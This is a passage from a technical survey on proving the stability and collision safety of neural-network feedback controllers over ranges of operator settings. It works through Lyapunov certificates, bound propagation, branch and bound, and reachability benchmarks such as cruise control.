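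In the example, the linear part is G(z) = 1/(z − 1.5), where z stands for a shift of one time step. It has one unstable mode. As z moves around the unit circle, G traces a circle whose diameter runs from −2 to −0.4. The gain scales the sector to [0.762θ, θ], so the disc's diameter runs from −1/(0.762θ) to −1/θ. The disc fits inside the circle when 1/(0.762θ) < 2 and 1/θ > 0.4, which again gives 0.657 < θ < 2.5.

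With several states, the criterion is sufficient but no longer necessary, so it can reject safe gains. Testing only the linear loops with gains inside the sector is not enough in general. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it would be, but later counterexamples disproved this. It is enough for some positive systems, whose states (such as concentrations or tank levels) can never become negative. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) uses this approach to find a safe sector from −3 to −1.276 for one network-controlled loop, by testing one linear system at each end. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar endpoint result that holds for every constant delay.

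A single sector around a whole network is often loose, so Yin and colleagues bound each neuron separately. They choose a range for the inputs to the first layer, compute the resulting ranges through the later layers, and derive a local sector for each neuron. A computer then searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases for every function within those sectors. If it finds one, it gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop is certain to converge.

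They applied the method to an inverted pendulum controlled by a network they had trained by reinforcement learning, with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They assumed that the angle stayed within 0.73 radians and the first-layer inputs within 0.1, so the ellipsoid had to lie inside both limits. Wider limits leave room for a larger ellipsoid but loosen the sector bounds, so the search for a certificate may fail. The certificate covers one fixed policy. An output gain θ would only rescale the sectors, but a setting that enters the network as an input can change all of them.

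### Settings that enter the network

A new target usually moves the loop's equilibrium, and many proofs exclude this case. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, certify a loop whose plant parameters vary, but they assume that the equilibrium does not change, which they describe as standard. Yin and colleagues can centre their sectors on a non-zero equilibrium, but the sectors then depend on its location, so each new target needs a new calculation.

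Even with the gain fixed at θ = 1, well inside the safe region, the one-state plant can lose its stable resting point if the operator chooses a target r, so that u = −2 tanh(x − r). A resting point must satisfy x = 2 tanh(x − r). With r = 0.3, the loop has a stable resting point at 0.62, about twice the target. As r rises, this point and the unstable equilibrium above it approach each other, and at r ≈ 0.533 they merge and disappear. With r = 0.6, a state that starts exactly on target moves to 0.9 at the next step and never settles.

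The policy fails because it applies no action at the target, where the plant needs a constant push of −r to stay still. Adding −r to the action restores the original equation, with x − r in place of x. A learned policy has to learn the right holding action for each target, and its structure does not guarantee that it has done so for a target it was not trained on.

The network's response to a setting can also take almost any form, so the vertex result for linear loops no longer applies. Suppose a network converts a panel setting s between 0 and 1 into the gain

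θ = 0.4 + 2.2|s − 0.5|.

Two neurons are enough to compute this. The gain is 1.5 at both ends of the panel, which is safe for all |x| ≤ 1. It is 0.4 in the middle, which is too weak to stabilise the loop even for x near zero. All settings from about 0.38 to 0.62 are unsafe, so testing only the two ends would miss an unsafe region covering nearly a quarter of the range.

Training can produce policies that differ sharply between settings. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) considers tasks in which an actuator may work in reverse, and the policy receives +1 or −1 to indicate the actuator's direction. The best actions in the two cases are often nearly opposite. If the network's output varies continuously with this input, at each state some value between −1 and +1 must produce an action of zero.

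For the same reason, there is usually no formula for the boundary of the safe region. In a linear loop, root crossings mark the boundary. In the example, the boundary is at θ = 0.657, where a distant equilibrium reaches the edge of the starting range. No root crosses the stability limit there, because the linear factor at zero is 0.843. With one neuron, we could still write down the boundary's position, but with hundreds of neurons and several states, the equilibria and the edges of the region of attraction have no general closed form.

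### The cost of an exact answer

Without a formula, one can try to compute an exact answer numerically, but this is difficult even for a single pass through a network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, v) for an input v. The basic verification question is whether any input in a given set produces an output in a bad set, where both sets are defined by linear inequalities.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that this question is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues had claimed the result earlier, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in that proof. The question is hard because neurons can switch on and off. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, which computers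 solve efficiently. But k neurons have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. In the aircraft benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues, each network has 100 ReLU neurons, which allows about 10³⁰ patterns, although many of them cannot occur.

To prove hardness, Sälzer and Lange encode a logic puzzle known as 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Network inputs are real numbers, so the encoding needs a way to force them to be 0 or 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the function

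z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring z = 0 has this effect. Other parts of the network represent "and", "or" and "not", and a valid input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a corresponding hardness result for showing that no bad output exists. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound.

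A closed loop applies the network repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each layer whose output becomes their next input. This covers a closed loop if the plant model can also be written as a ReLU network. They ask whether any start in a box can reach a bad set, and show that the difficulty depends on the time limit:

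- If the computing time may grow with the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it may grow only with the number of digits in the time limit, the problem is NEXP-complete, and provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists.
- With no time limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give a correct answer for every network.

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, it is not known whether any algorithm can answer even the single-pass question exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that such an algorithm exists only if one exists for a long-standing open problem about real numbers and the exponential function. Allowing a small numerical tolerance makes the question decidable, as *Verisig* (2018) argues for sigmoid networks. Bournez and colleagues show that it is still NP-complete for tanh networks with six neurons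 per layer.

These are worst-case results. The networks in the undecidability proof are built to simulate arbitrary computer programs, and a trained controller may be much easier to analyse. An invariant set can still prove that a particular control loop stays safe for all time. The results do rule out a general procedure that always returns the exact answer quickly, as the Routh-Hurwitz test does.

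### Settings outside the training data

A policy may also behave badly at a new setting because its training never covered that setting. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning tends to overfit to its training conditions. Experiments on robots and simulated plants show that performance drops, but they do not measure stability.

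In *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) trained robot policies on human demonstrations recorded with several low-level controllers. The policy outputs a target motion, which the low-level controller turns into motor torques using a stiffness gain and a damping gain. They tested the policies on real robots at four pairs of gains not used in training. A policy trained on the pooled data succeeded in 28.5 percent of trials, compared with 52 percent for a policy that also received recordings of how the robot moved under the current controller.

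Their surface-wiping experiment helps explain why a change of gain can make a policy fail. At low stiffness, pressing against the surface succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of trials, and cautious tracing in only 15 to 25 percent. At high stiffness, tracing succeeded in 75 to 85 percent, and pressing produced excessive contact forces. A policy that has learned only one strategy can't adapt to the other gain by rescaling its actions.

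A learned policy can perform worse with a wrong setting than with no setting at all. *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (2025) tested a robot policy on steep upward stairs with an input that described the terrain. With the correct description, the policy succeeded in 1,892 of 2,000 runs. With the description for downward stairs and randomly chosen robot data, it succeeded in 1,323, fewer than the 1,580 for a policy without such inputs. Both terrains were familiar, so the experiment measures the effect of a wrong setting rather than an untrained one.

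Target values, or set-points, can cause similar trouble. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained policies to follow set-points in a simulated chemical reactor. Outside the training range, a standard policy followed the set-point less well than one with a built-in PID controller. Poor tracking is not the same as instability, and none of these experiments shows a loop that is stable at two trained settings and unstable between them. The evidence that this can happen is mathematical, as in the two-neuron example.

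### What linearisation still proves

Linearisation can still be useful if the policy is smooth at the resting point. A computer can then calculate the policy's derivatives there and apply the linear tests to each setting. A pass proves that all states close enough to the resting point converge to it. A clear failure, with a factor larger than 1 in size, proves that the resting point is unstable. In the example, the test correctly rules out every gain below 0.5 or above 2.5 without simulation.

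A pass does not tell us how close is close enough. At θ = 0.6 the state must start within 0.79 of zero, and at θ = 0.51 within about 0.25, though both gains pass. We can recover a guaranteed distance by bounding the error of the linear approximation. Since (tanh x)/x is at least 1 − x²/3, the ratio x⁺/x stays below 1 whenever

x² < 3(1 − 0.5/θ).

At θ = 0.6 this proves convergence from every |x| < 0.707, which is most of the true region. That may be enough for a cooling loop that stays near its target and has a known limit on disturbances, but not for start-up, large target changes or recovery from a fault.

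Linearisation also complements computer checks of a Lyapunov function. The function cannot decrease further at the target, so the check described by Li and colleagues allows a small tolerance there. A linear proof with an error bound can cover the small neighbourhood around the target, while the computer checks the rest of the box.

If every bias in a ReLU policy is zero, all the first-layer neurons switch at x = 0, and the policy may have no derivative at this target, where the engineer wants to linearise. The loop can then follow different linear rules on different sides of the target, so testing one rule does not prove that the whole loop is stable.

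## Can stability be proved for a whole range of settings?

For small systems, a computer can prove that a learned policy is stable at every setting in an interval by treating the setting as an input to the calculation, alongside the state. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which rises steeply with the combined number of states and settings.

### The condition to check

In discrete time, write the closed loop at setting θ as x⁺ = g(x, θ), where x⁺ is the next state. Choose a box B of states around the target and a box Θ of settings. Let V(x, θ) be a candidate Lyapunov function, whose decrease is still to be proved. Finally, choose a level ρ > 0 and a small fraction κ between 0 and 1. Every pair (x, θ) in the two boxes must then satisfy

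[V(g(x, θ), θ) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x, θ) and g(x, θ) ∈ B] or V(x, θ) ≥ ρ.

Suppose this holds and the operator keeps θ fixed. A state in B with V below ρ moves to another state in B, where V is lower by at least the fraction κ. V is still below ρ, so the same argument applies to the next step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state converges to the target. To cover a required set of starting states X₀, one must also check that X₀ lies in B and that V(x, θ) < ρ for every x in X₀ and every θ in Θ.

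The test allows V ≥ ρ as an alternative because the software accepts only boxes, while the set where V is below a given level usually has a curved boundary. Without this alternative, V would also have to decrease in the corners of the box, and Li and colleagues warn that this stricter test often fails even when V is a valid certificate.

They state the condition for x alone. It extends directly to θ, because the software bounds any function built from standard operations and does not distinguish states from settings. The closest variant in their tutorial adds a disturbance w as another input. In that variant, V depends only on x, w may change at every step, and the right-hand side of the condition includes an allowance for w. This keeps the state inside a region but does not make it converge while the disturbance lasts.

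### Bounding a network over a whole box

The program in the tutorial, α,β-CROWN, checks the condition using bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds over a whole box. It breaks the policy, the plant model and V into elementary operations and encloses each one between two linear functions.

For a ReLU neuron whose input v lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the bounds are

αv ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

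with any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph, and the program can tune α to tighten the lower one. If ℓ and u have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off and the bounds are exact.

Products arise when a gain multiplies the policy's output. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which expands to

pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

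The right-hand side is linear in p and q. The upper limits of p and q give a second lower bound, and combining the upper limit of one with the lower limit of the other gives two upper bounds.

The program starts from the final expression and substitutes these lines backwards, one operation at a time, until only the inputs remain. To bound the result from below, it uses the lower line for a quantity with a positive coefficient and the upper line for one with a negative coefficient. This yields a linear function of the states and settings that lies below the true expression throughout the box. The function's minimum over the box is easy to compute because it occurs at a corner. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

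The two-neuron network from the previous section shows why the lines matter. It turns a panel setting s between 0 and 1 into the gain 0.4 + 2.2|s − 0.5|, computing |s − 0.5| as max(0, s − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − s). Each neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper lines are 0.5s and 0.5(1 − s). They add up to 0.5, so the gain is at most 1.5, which is its true maximum. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately by 0.5 and their sum by 1. This allows a gain of 2.6, above the stability limit of 2.5, so the proof would fail. The linear bounds are tighter because they take into account that both neurons receive the same s and so cannot both be at their maximum.

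### Splitting the range of settings

The one-state loop x⁺ = 1.5x − θ tanh x is small enough to follow the whole procedure by hand. Let B be the states with |x| ≤ 1, and choose V = x², κ = 0.001 and ρ slightly above 1, so that the condition exempts no state in B. Since tanh is symmetric about zero, it is enough to consider x from 0 to 1. On that range tanh x lies between the straight lines 0.762x and x. Combining these with the product bounds gives, for every θ from a to b,

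(1.5 − b)x ≤ x⁺ ≤ (1.5 − 0.762a)x.

For θ from 0.75 to 1, this means 0.5x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.929x. V then falls by at least 13 percent at every step, so this one calculation proves stability for every setting in the interval.

For every θ from 0.5 to 0.625, a start at x = 1 leads to a next state between 1.02 and 1.12. That state is outside B, so the whole interval fails. Between 0.625 and 0.75 the upper factor is 1.024, which proves neither safety nor failure, so the interval needs splitting. Bounding each interval and splitting the undecided ones is called branch and bound.

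| Settings θ | Next state from x = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.738 to 0.929 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 1.024 to 1.119 | rejected |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.929 to 1.024 | split |
| 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.929 to 0.976 | proved |
| 0.625 to 0.65625 | 1.0002 to 1.024 | rejected |
| 0.65625 to 0.6875 | 0.976 to 1.0002 | split |

Each further split halves the undecided strip. After five more splits, the strip is less than 0.001 wide and close to 0.657, the limit found earlier by algebra.

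The same procedure works on the panel setting s. Splitting the range of s at its midpoint fixes each neuron as on or off in each half, so the bounds on the gain become exact. For s from 0 to 0.25 the gain lies between 0.95 and 1.5, and for s from 0.25 to 0.375 it lies between 0.675 and 0.95, so both intervals pass. For s from 0.4375 to 0.5 the gain is at most 0.54, so the interval fails. A few splits therefore certify every setting up to 0.375 and, by symmetry, every setting from 0.625 upwards. They also show that the middle of the panel is unsafe.

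On larger problems, α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries bounding the whole box in a single pass, then begins splitting the box into pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program can cut each piece along its longest side, or along the input whose side length times the slope of the linear bound is largest. It stops when every piece has passed, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

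When θ is an input, a single pair (x, θ) that violates the condition refutes the claim for the whole interval, even if nearly all the settings in it are safe. To map the safe settings, an engineer therefore has to divide Θ in an outer loop and run the check on each piece. Rejecting a whole piece, as in the table, requires a violation at every setting in it. It is enough to find one state that violates the condition at all of them.

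### One Lyapunov function or a family

In this example V = x² worked for every safe setting, but one quadratic function is not always enough. Although the PI controller is stable at every setting with kP from 0 to 2 and kI from 1 to 5, no single quadratic function proves this for the whole range.

A function that depends on the setting removes this obstacle. At each stable setting of a linear loop ẋ = A(θ)x, the equation

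A(θ)ᵀP(θ) + P(θ)A(θ) = −I

has exactly one solution P(θ), where I is the identity matrix. The solution is positive definite and varies continuously with the gains. V(x, θ) = xᵀP(θ)x therefore proves stability at every frozen setting in the box. For a learned policy, V can itself be a network that receives θ as an input.

When V depends on θ, the certified region, where V(x, θ) < ρ, changes shape with θ, so an operator who may choose any setting can rely only on starting states that belong to all of these regions. A single function for all settings gives one region and is also more useful when settings change during operation. A compromise is to divide Θ into a few intervals and look for one function on each.

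### When the target moves

Since V has to be zero at the resting point x*(θ), which usually moves with the target, the natural approach is to measure the state from there. With e = x − x*(θ), the loop becomes

e⁺ = g(x*(θ) + e, θ) − x*(θ),

and the target is always e = 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use a form of V that suits this shift:

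V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here φ is a neural network, R is a trained matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. V is zero at x* and positive elsewhere for any network weights. All their examples have a fixed target at zero, but replacing x* with x*(θ) preserves both properties for every target.

If the policy applies the correct holding action, the shift can remove the target from the problem. In the one-state loop, a target r adds 0.5r to the equation for e. The correction described earlier adds −r to the action, which the plant multiplies by 0.5, so the correction cancels that term and leaves e⁺ = 1.5e − θ tanh e. One proof then covers every target, provided that the box of starting states moves with the target and the actuator can supply the extra action.

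Without that correction the resting point for r = 0.3 is at about 0.62, and a function centred on 0.3 fails immediately, because a state that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.45. The resting point has no simple formula, so one would have to compute it numerically for each small interval of r and allow for the error. It is often easier to change the controller. If u*(θ) is the known holding action, the rule

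u = π(x, θ) − π(x*(θ), θ) + u*(θ)

makes the target a resting point by construction, though not necessarily a stable one.

The equations may still depend on the setting after the coordinates are shifted. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) studies a vehicle that follows a circular path. The states are the vehicle's deviations from the path in position and angle, and both should be zero on any circle. But the holding action, the tangent of the steering angle, equals the vehicle's length divided by the circle's radius. For the paper's one-metre vehicle, this is 0.1 at a radius of ten metres and would be 0.2 at five. The radius also affects how the deviations evolve, so it has to remain an input to the check.

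### Training a policy that is easier to verify

What the method can verify in practice depends partly on how the network was trained. A common approach is to search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, train the policy and V on them, and repeat. This removes counterexamples but doesn't tighten the computed bounds, so the final verification may take hours.

Shi and colleagues train the networks using the bounds. For each piece of the box, they compute a guaranteed upper limit on how badly the condition could fail, and adjust the networks to push that limit below zero. Standard training methods can do this because the bounds are computed with differentiable operations. Their program begins with tens of thousands of pieces and keeps splitting those that fail, ending with 20 to 30 million in the largest cases. α,β-CROWN then starts from the same pieces and finishes the proof. The training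 also has to reward a large certified region, since otherwise it could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere.

Their results cover systems with two to eight inputs. The policies are small, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. The last column below gives the volume of the certified region as a fraction of the volume of the box of states.

| System | Inputs | Pieces examined in final check | Verification time | Share of box certified |
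|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 12 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 60,079 | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 41 million | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 154 million | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

In the lidar case the controller does not observe the state directly, so the check covers eight dimensions, four for the true state and four for the estimation error. A share of 0.1 percent is less extreme than it looks, because in eight dimensions a box with sides about two fifths as long has only 0.1 percent of the volume.

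The best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples, needed 1.1 hours to verify the six-input quadrotor and 8.9 hours for the lidar version, and it certified regions 16 and 164 times smaller, respectively. Much of the gain comes from reusing the pieces made during training. Without them, the lidar proof did not finish within 12 hours. Training took longer, so the total time for the six-input quadrotor rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5 hours. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the certified-training method, report a smaller speed-up, fivefold for the planar quadrotor.

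None of these benchmarks includes an operator setting. An engineer could add θ as an extra input to the training and the final check, since the method works for any condition whose violation the software can bound. That helps only while the policy can still be trained. Once the policy is deployed and fixed, an engineer can still train V for it, but has to accept whatever bounds the policy's weights allow.

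### Other ways to run the check

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for a state that satisfies a list of constraints or prove that none exists. They can prove stability by showing that no state violates the Lyapunov condition. The solver dReal accepts a wide range of nonlinear functions and works to a small numerical tolerance. Li and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, consider such solvers slower because they make little use of parallel hardware, but give no timings for the comparison. Their tool can also read problems written for dReal.

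Mixed-integer programming describes ReLU neurons exactly, using one yes-or-no variable a for each neuron that may be on or off. For an input v between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

y − s = v,  0 ≤ y ≤ ua,  0 ≤ s ≤ −ℓ(1 − a).

If a = 1, s must be zero and y equals v, and if a = 0, y is zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the state space into cells, replace the plant model in each cell with linear bounds, and compute an upper bound on the change in V. A cell passes if that upper bound is negative.

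They tested six forms of V on the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle, with five runs each. The policies had 177 parameters and the neural versions of V just over 300. Of the 60 runs, 59 certified the initial box within the 15-minute limit, and the average total time, including training, ranged from about one to six minutes. Both systems have only two states, so these times are weak evidence about larger ones. After proving the initial box, their program checks successive rings around it, without retraining, until one fails. For the best form of V on the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821. One could extend a proved interval of settings in the same way.

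Sum-of-squares methods turn the search for V into an optimisation problem over polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a form efficiently. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, describe a method for plants with polynomial equations. A ReLU neuron fits this framework exactly, because y = max(0, v) is equivalent to

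y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y(y − v) = 0.

No polynomial equation describes tanh, so the method has to enclose it in a larger set, which weakens the proof. Detailleur and colleagues propose training with cx/√(1 + (cx)²) instead, which has nearly the same shape when c = 1.171 and can be described exactly with polynomials. They report that earlier work with this approach handled networks of up to several hundred neurons, far more than in the certified-training benchmarks, but only for polynomial plants. A setting θ between a and b could be added as another variable with the constraint (θ − a)(b − θ) ≥ 0.

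For their pendulum, Yin and colleagues use quadratic constraints that replace each neuron with a sector. Talukder and Kumar use even less information about the network. They split the action into a linear part Kx and a correction from the network, then compute a limit L on how steeply the correction may vary with the state. Any network within that limit stabilises the plant for all parameter values in a known set, even if those parameters vary over time. A designer can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as it stays within L. But a network that exceeds L may still stabilise the plant, since the proof uses no other information about the network.

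### The limits of these proofs

All these methods need much more computation as inputs are added. With branch and bound, cutting each of d inputs into m parts gives mᵈ pieces. Suppose the lidar quadrotor had one operator setting, and the proof had to split its range into ten slices, each as hard to check as the original problem. The check would take 8 hours instead of 0.8, and with three such settings it would take about 33 days. Splitting only where the bounds are loose can greatly reduce the number of pieces, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has worked only in low dimensions, and suggest splitting on the states of individual neurons as well as on inputs.

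A second gap is at the target, where the decrease in V becomes too small for numerical bounds to confirm. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and acknowledge that their check does not establish asymptotic stability. For continuous time, a 2025 theorem by Li and colleagues requires V to decrease only where its value is between c₁ and c₂, and requires the motion to point inwards where the region meets the edge of the box. The theorem guarantees that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller region V ≤ c₁ and stays there, but not that it settles at the target.

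For a smooth policy, bounds on derivatives can close this gap for a whole interval of settings. In the one-state loop, the slope of x⁺ with respect to x is 1.5 − θ(1 − tanh²x). This slope lies between 0.5 and 0.758 for |x| ≤ 0.1 and θ between 0.75 and 1, so the distance to the target shrinks by at least 24 percent per step, however close the state is. α,β-CROWN can also compute such bounds for networks.

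A failed proof doesn't show that a setting is unsafe, because the bounds may have been too loose, the time limit too short or V badly chosen. The form of V can make a large difference. In one series of pendulum runs, Ledesma Martin and Pauli required V to lie between two multiples of the squared distance from the target, and retrained the policy and V for each choice of limits. The certified area was 232 with the loosest limits and 1,511 with the tightest. A more flexible V is not always better. On the path-tracking vehicle, a plain quadratic function gave the largest region after expansion, on average more than twice the size of the region from the best neural one.

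The loop can still converge from a state that is a genuine counterexample to the Lyapunov condition. Suppose an engineer requires V to fall by 10 percent per step in the one-state loop, instead of 0.1 percent. The lowest setting that passes then rises from 0.657 to 0.724, and at θ = 0.7 the verifier reports x = 1 as a counterexample. From there, the loop moves to x = 0.967 and goes on to converge. To find out whether a rejected setting is unsafe, the engineer has to follow the loop from the counterexample.

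## Can a collision or limit violation be ruled out for a whole range of settings?

A simulation follows the loop from one starting state at one setting, while forward reachability follows it from a whole set of starting states at once, and that set can include a range of settings. Forward reachability doesn't need a Lyapunov function to prove that no run starting in the set causes a collision or crosses a limit within a fixed time.

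### Following a set of states

Sasaki and colleagues report on ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. In its cruise-control benchmark, a network reads the measurements every 0.1 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. For each such period, a reachability tool repeats four steps:

1. Start with a set that encloses every state the cars could be in.
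2. Compute guaranteed bounds on the network's command over that set, for example by bound propagation.
3. Enclose the plant's motion over the next 0.1 seconds, for every state in the set and every command within the bounds.
4. Compare the enclosure with the unsafe set, then use the states at the end of the period as the next starting set.

Step 3 has to cover every moment of the period, because a violation could begin and end between two readings. In the benchmark, a car's acceleration a follows the command a_c with a lag,

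da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²,

where v is the car's speed and the last term is air drag. Suppose a car starts with a = 0 and a speed between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the bounds on the command are −1 and 0. After 0.1 seconds its acceleration lies between −0.19 and −0.01, and the tool carries that interval into the next period. Fifty rounds cover five seconds.

Most nonlinear plants have no exact solution, so the tools CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. CORA stores sets with curved boundaries, and immrax simulates a larger system whose single trajectory bounds all trajectories of the original.

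### Why the enclosures grow

Some of the growth in the computed set is real, because trajectories can spread apart, but the rest comes from the method. For example, suppose a loop with two states rotates the state by 45° around the target at each step and brings it 10 percent closer. If the starting set is a square that extends 1 from the target in each direction, the true set after one step is a smaller, tilted square. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose that square in a box that extends 0.9√2, or about 1.27. After ten steps the true set extends only 0.35, but the computed box extends 11.2, which is 32 times as far. This compounding error is called the wrapping effect.

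Splitting the starting set reduces the error. If we cut each side of the square into ten parts, the 100 small enclosures together extend 1.43 after ten steps. But with six states, the same division would give a million boxes. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps a formula that spans several steps and computes numerical bounds less often. In the example, combining all ten rotations first and drawing one box at the end gives exactly 0.35.

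The way an expression is written also affects its bounds. An example in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) amounts to bounding 2a(b + a(c + 0.5)), with a between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, and c between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −5 and 0, which proves that the expression is never positive. If we multiply the expression out to 2a²c + 2ab + a², the bounds become −5.75 and 1.5, which are too loose to prove this. They are looser because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a as a separate quantity.

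### The cruise-control benchmark

The plant has six states: the position, speed and acceleration of a lead car and of the follower. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the time gap T, the follower's speed v, the distance D between the cars and their relative speed. The follower starts 79 to 100 metres behind the leader at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, while the leader is doing 32 to 32.2. The leader then brakes with a constant command of −2 metres per second squared. For five seconds, the distance must satisfy

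D ≥ 10 + T·v.

The competition fixes the set speed at 30 and the time gap at 1.4 seconds. All four tools verified the benchmark in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

A follower could satisfy this property while ignoring the leader. If it held 30.2 metres per second, it would still be at least 67 metres behind after five seconds, and the rule requires only 52.3. From the closest starting distance, it would first break the rule after about 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore shows that the network does not speed up dangerously, but it does not show that the network brakes when it has to.

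### Adding the settings as constant states

To cover a range of settings, we can add the set speed and the time gap to the plant as two states that never change:

dv_set/dt = 0,  dT/dt = 0.

The plant then has eight states, and the starting box has two more intervals, such as T from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. The tool passes these intervals to the network along with the measurements. JuliaReach already uses this technique in another benchmark, a simple car model called the unicycle, where it treats a small error in the acceleration as a constant of unknown size. Treating a value as constant misses some cases if the value can change during a run, but it is exact for a setting that stays fixed.

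None of the four tools ran the cruise-control benchmark over a range of set speeds or time gaps. One complication is that the required distance contains T, so an override changes the property as well as the network's behaviour. For the benchmark's starting states, the effect is large:

| Time gap T | Distance required at 30.2 m/s | What the follower must do for five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 40.2 m | Holding its speed is enough |
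| 1.4 s | 52.3 m | Holding its speed is enough |
| 1.8 s | 64.4 m | Holding its speed is enough |
| 2.2 s | 76.4 m | It must slow down |
| 2.4 s | 82.5 m | Some starts already break the rule |

No controller can pass with a time gap above about 2.28 seconds, because the closest starting distance is only 79 metres. This doesn't mean that long time gaps are dangerous. A car with a long gap would normally be further back when the leader brakes, so the starting set should also depend on the setting, for instance by requiring the initial D to exceed 10 + T·v by a fixed margin.

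Short gaps have the opposite problem. At T = 0.5 seconds and 30 metres per second, the rule requires only 25 metres, so a verified setting offers less protection than one at T = 1.4 seconds. An engineer who wants to rule out collisions at every setting should also check a condition that does not contain T, such as D > 0, over a long enough time.

The set speed does not appear in the rule, but it can still affect whether a car breaks it. If a higher set speed made the network command a steady acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the car closest to the leader would be about a metre too close after five seconds, even with T at 1.4.

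The product T·v also makes the bounds looser. A tool that computes the range of D and the range of the required distance separately may compare the smallest distance with the largest requirement, even if no single setting produces both. Bounding D − 10 − T·v as one expression avoids part of this error. Splitting the range of T into thin slices also helps, since at 30 metres per second the required distance varies by only 3 metres across a slice 0.1 seconds wide.

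For this benchmark, the extra computation looks manageable. Dividing each of the two ranges into 20 slices gives 400 runs. If each run takes as long as the original problem, JuliaReach would take about three minutes in total and CORA about 21.

### What the tools have verified

The table shows some of the 2026 results, with the time each tool took to complete a proof. All tools ran on the same 64-core server. "Unknown" again means the tool found neither a proof nor a violation, and a dash means no result appears for that tool.

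| Benchmark | Plant states | Network layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid network | 4 | 3 of 20 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.04 s | 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | – | unknown |
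| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | unknown | – | – | unknown |

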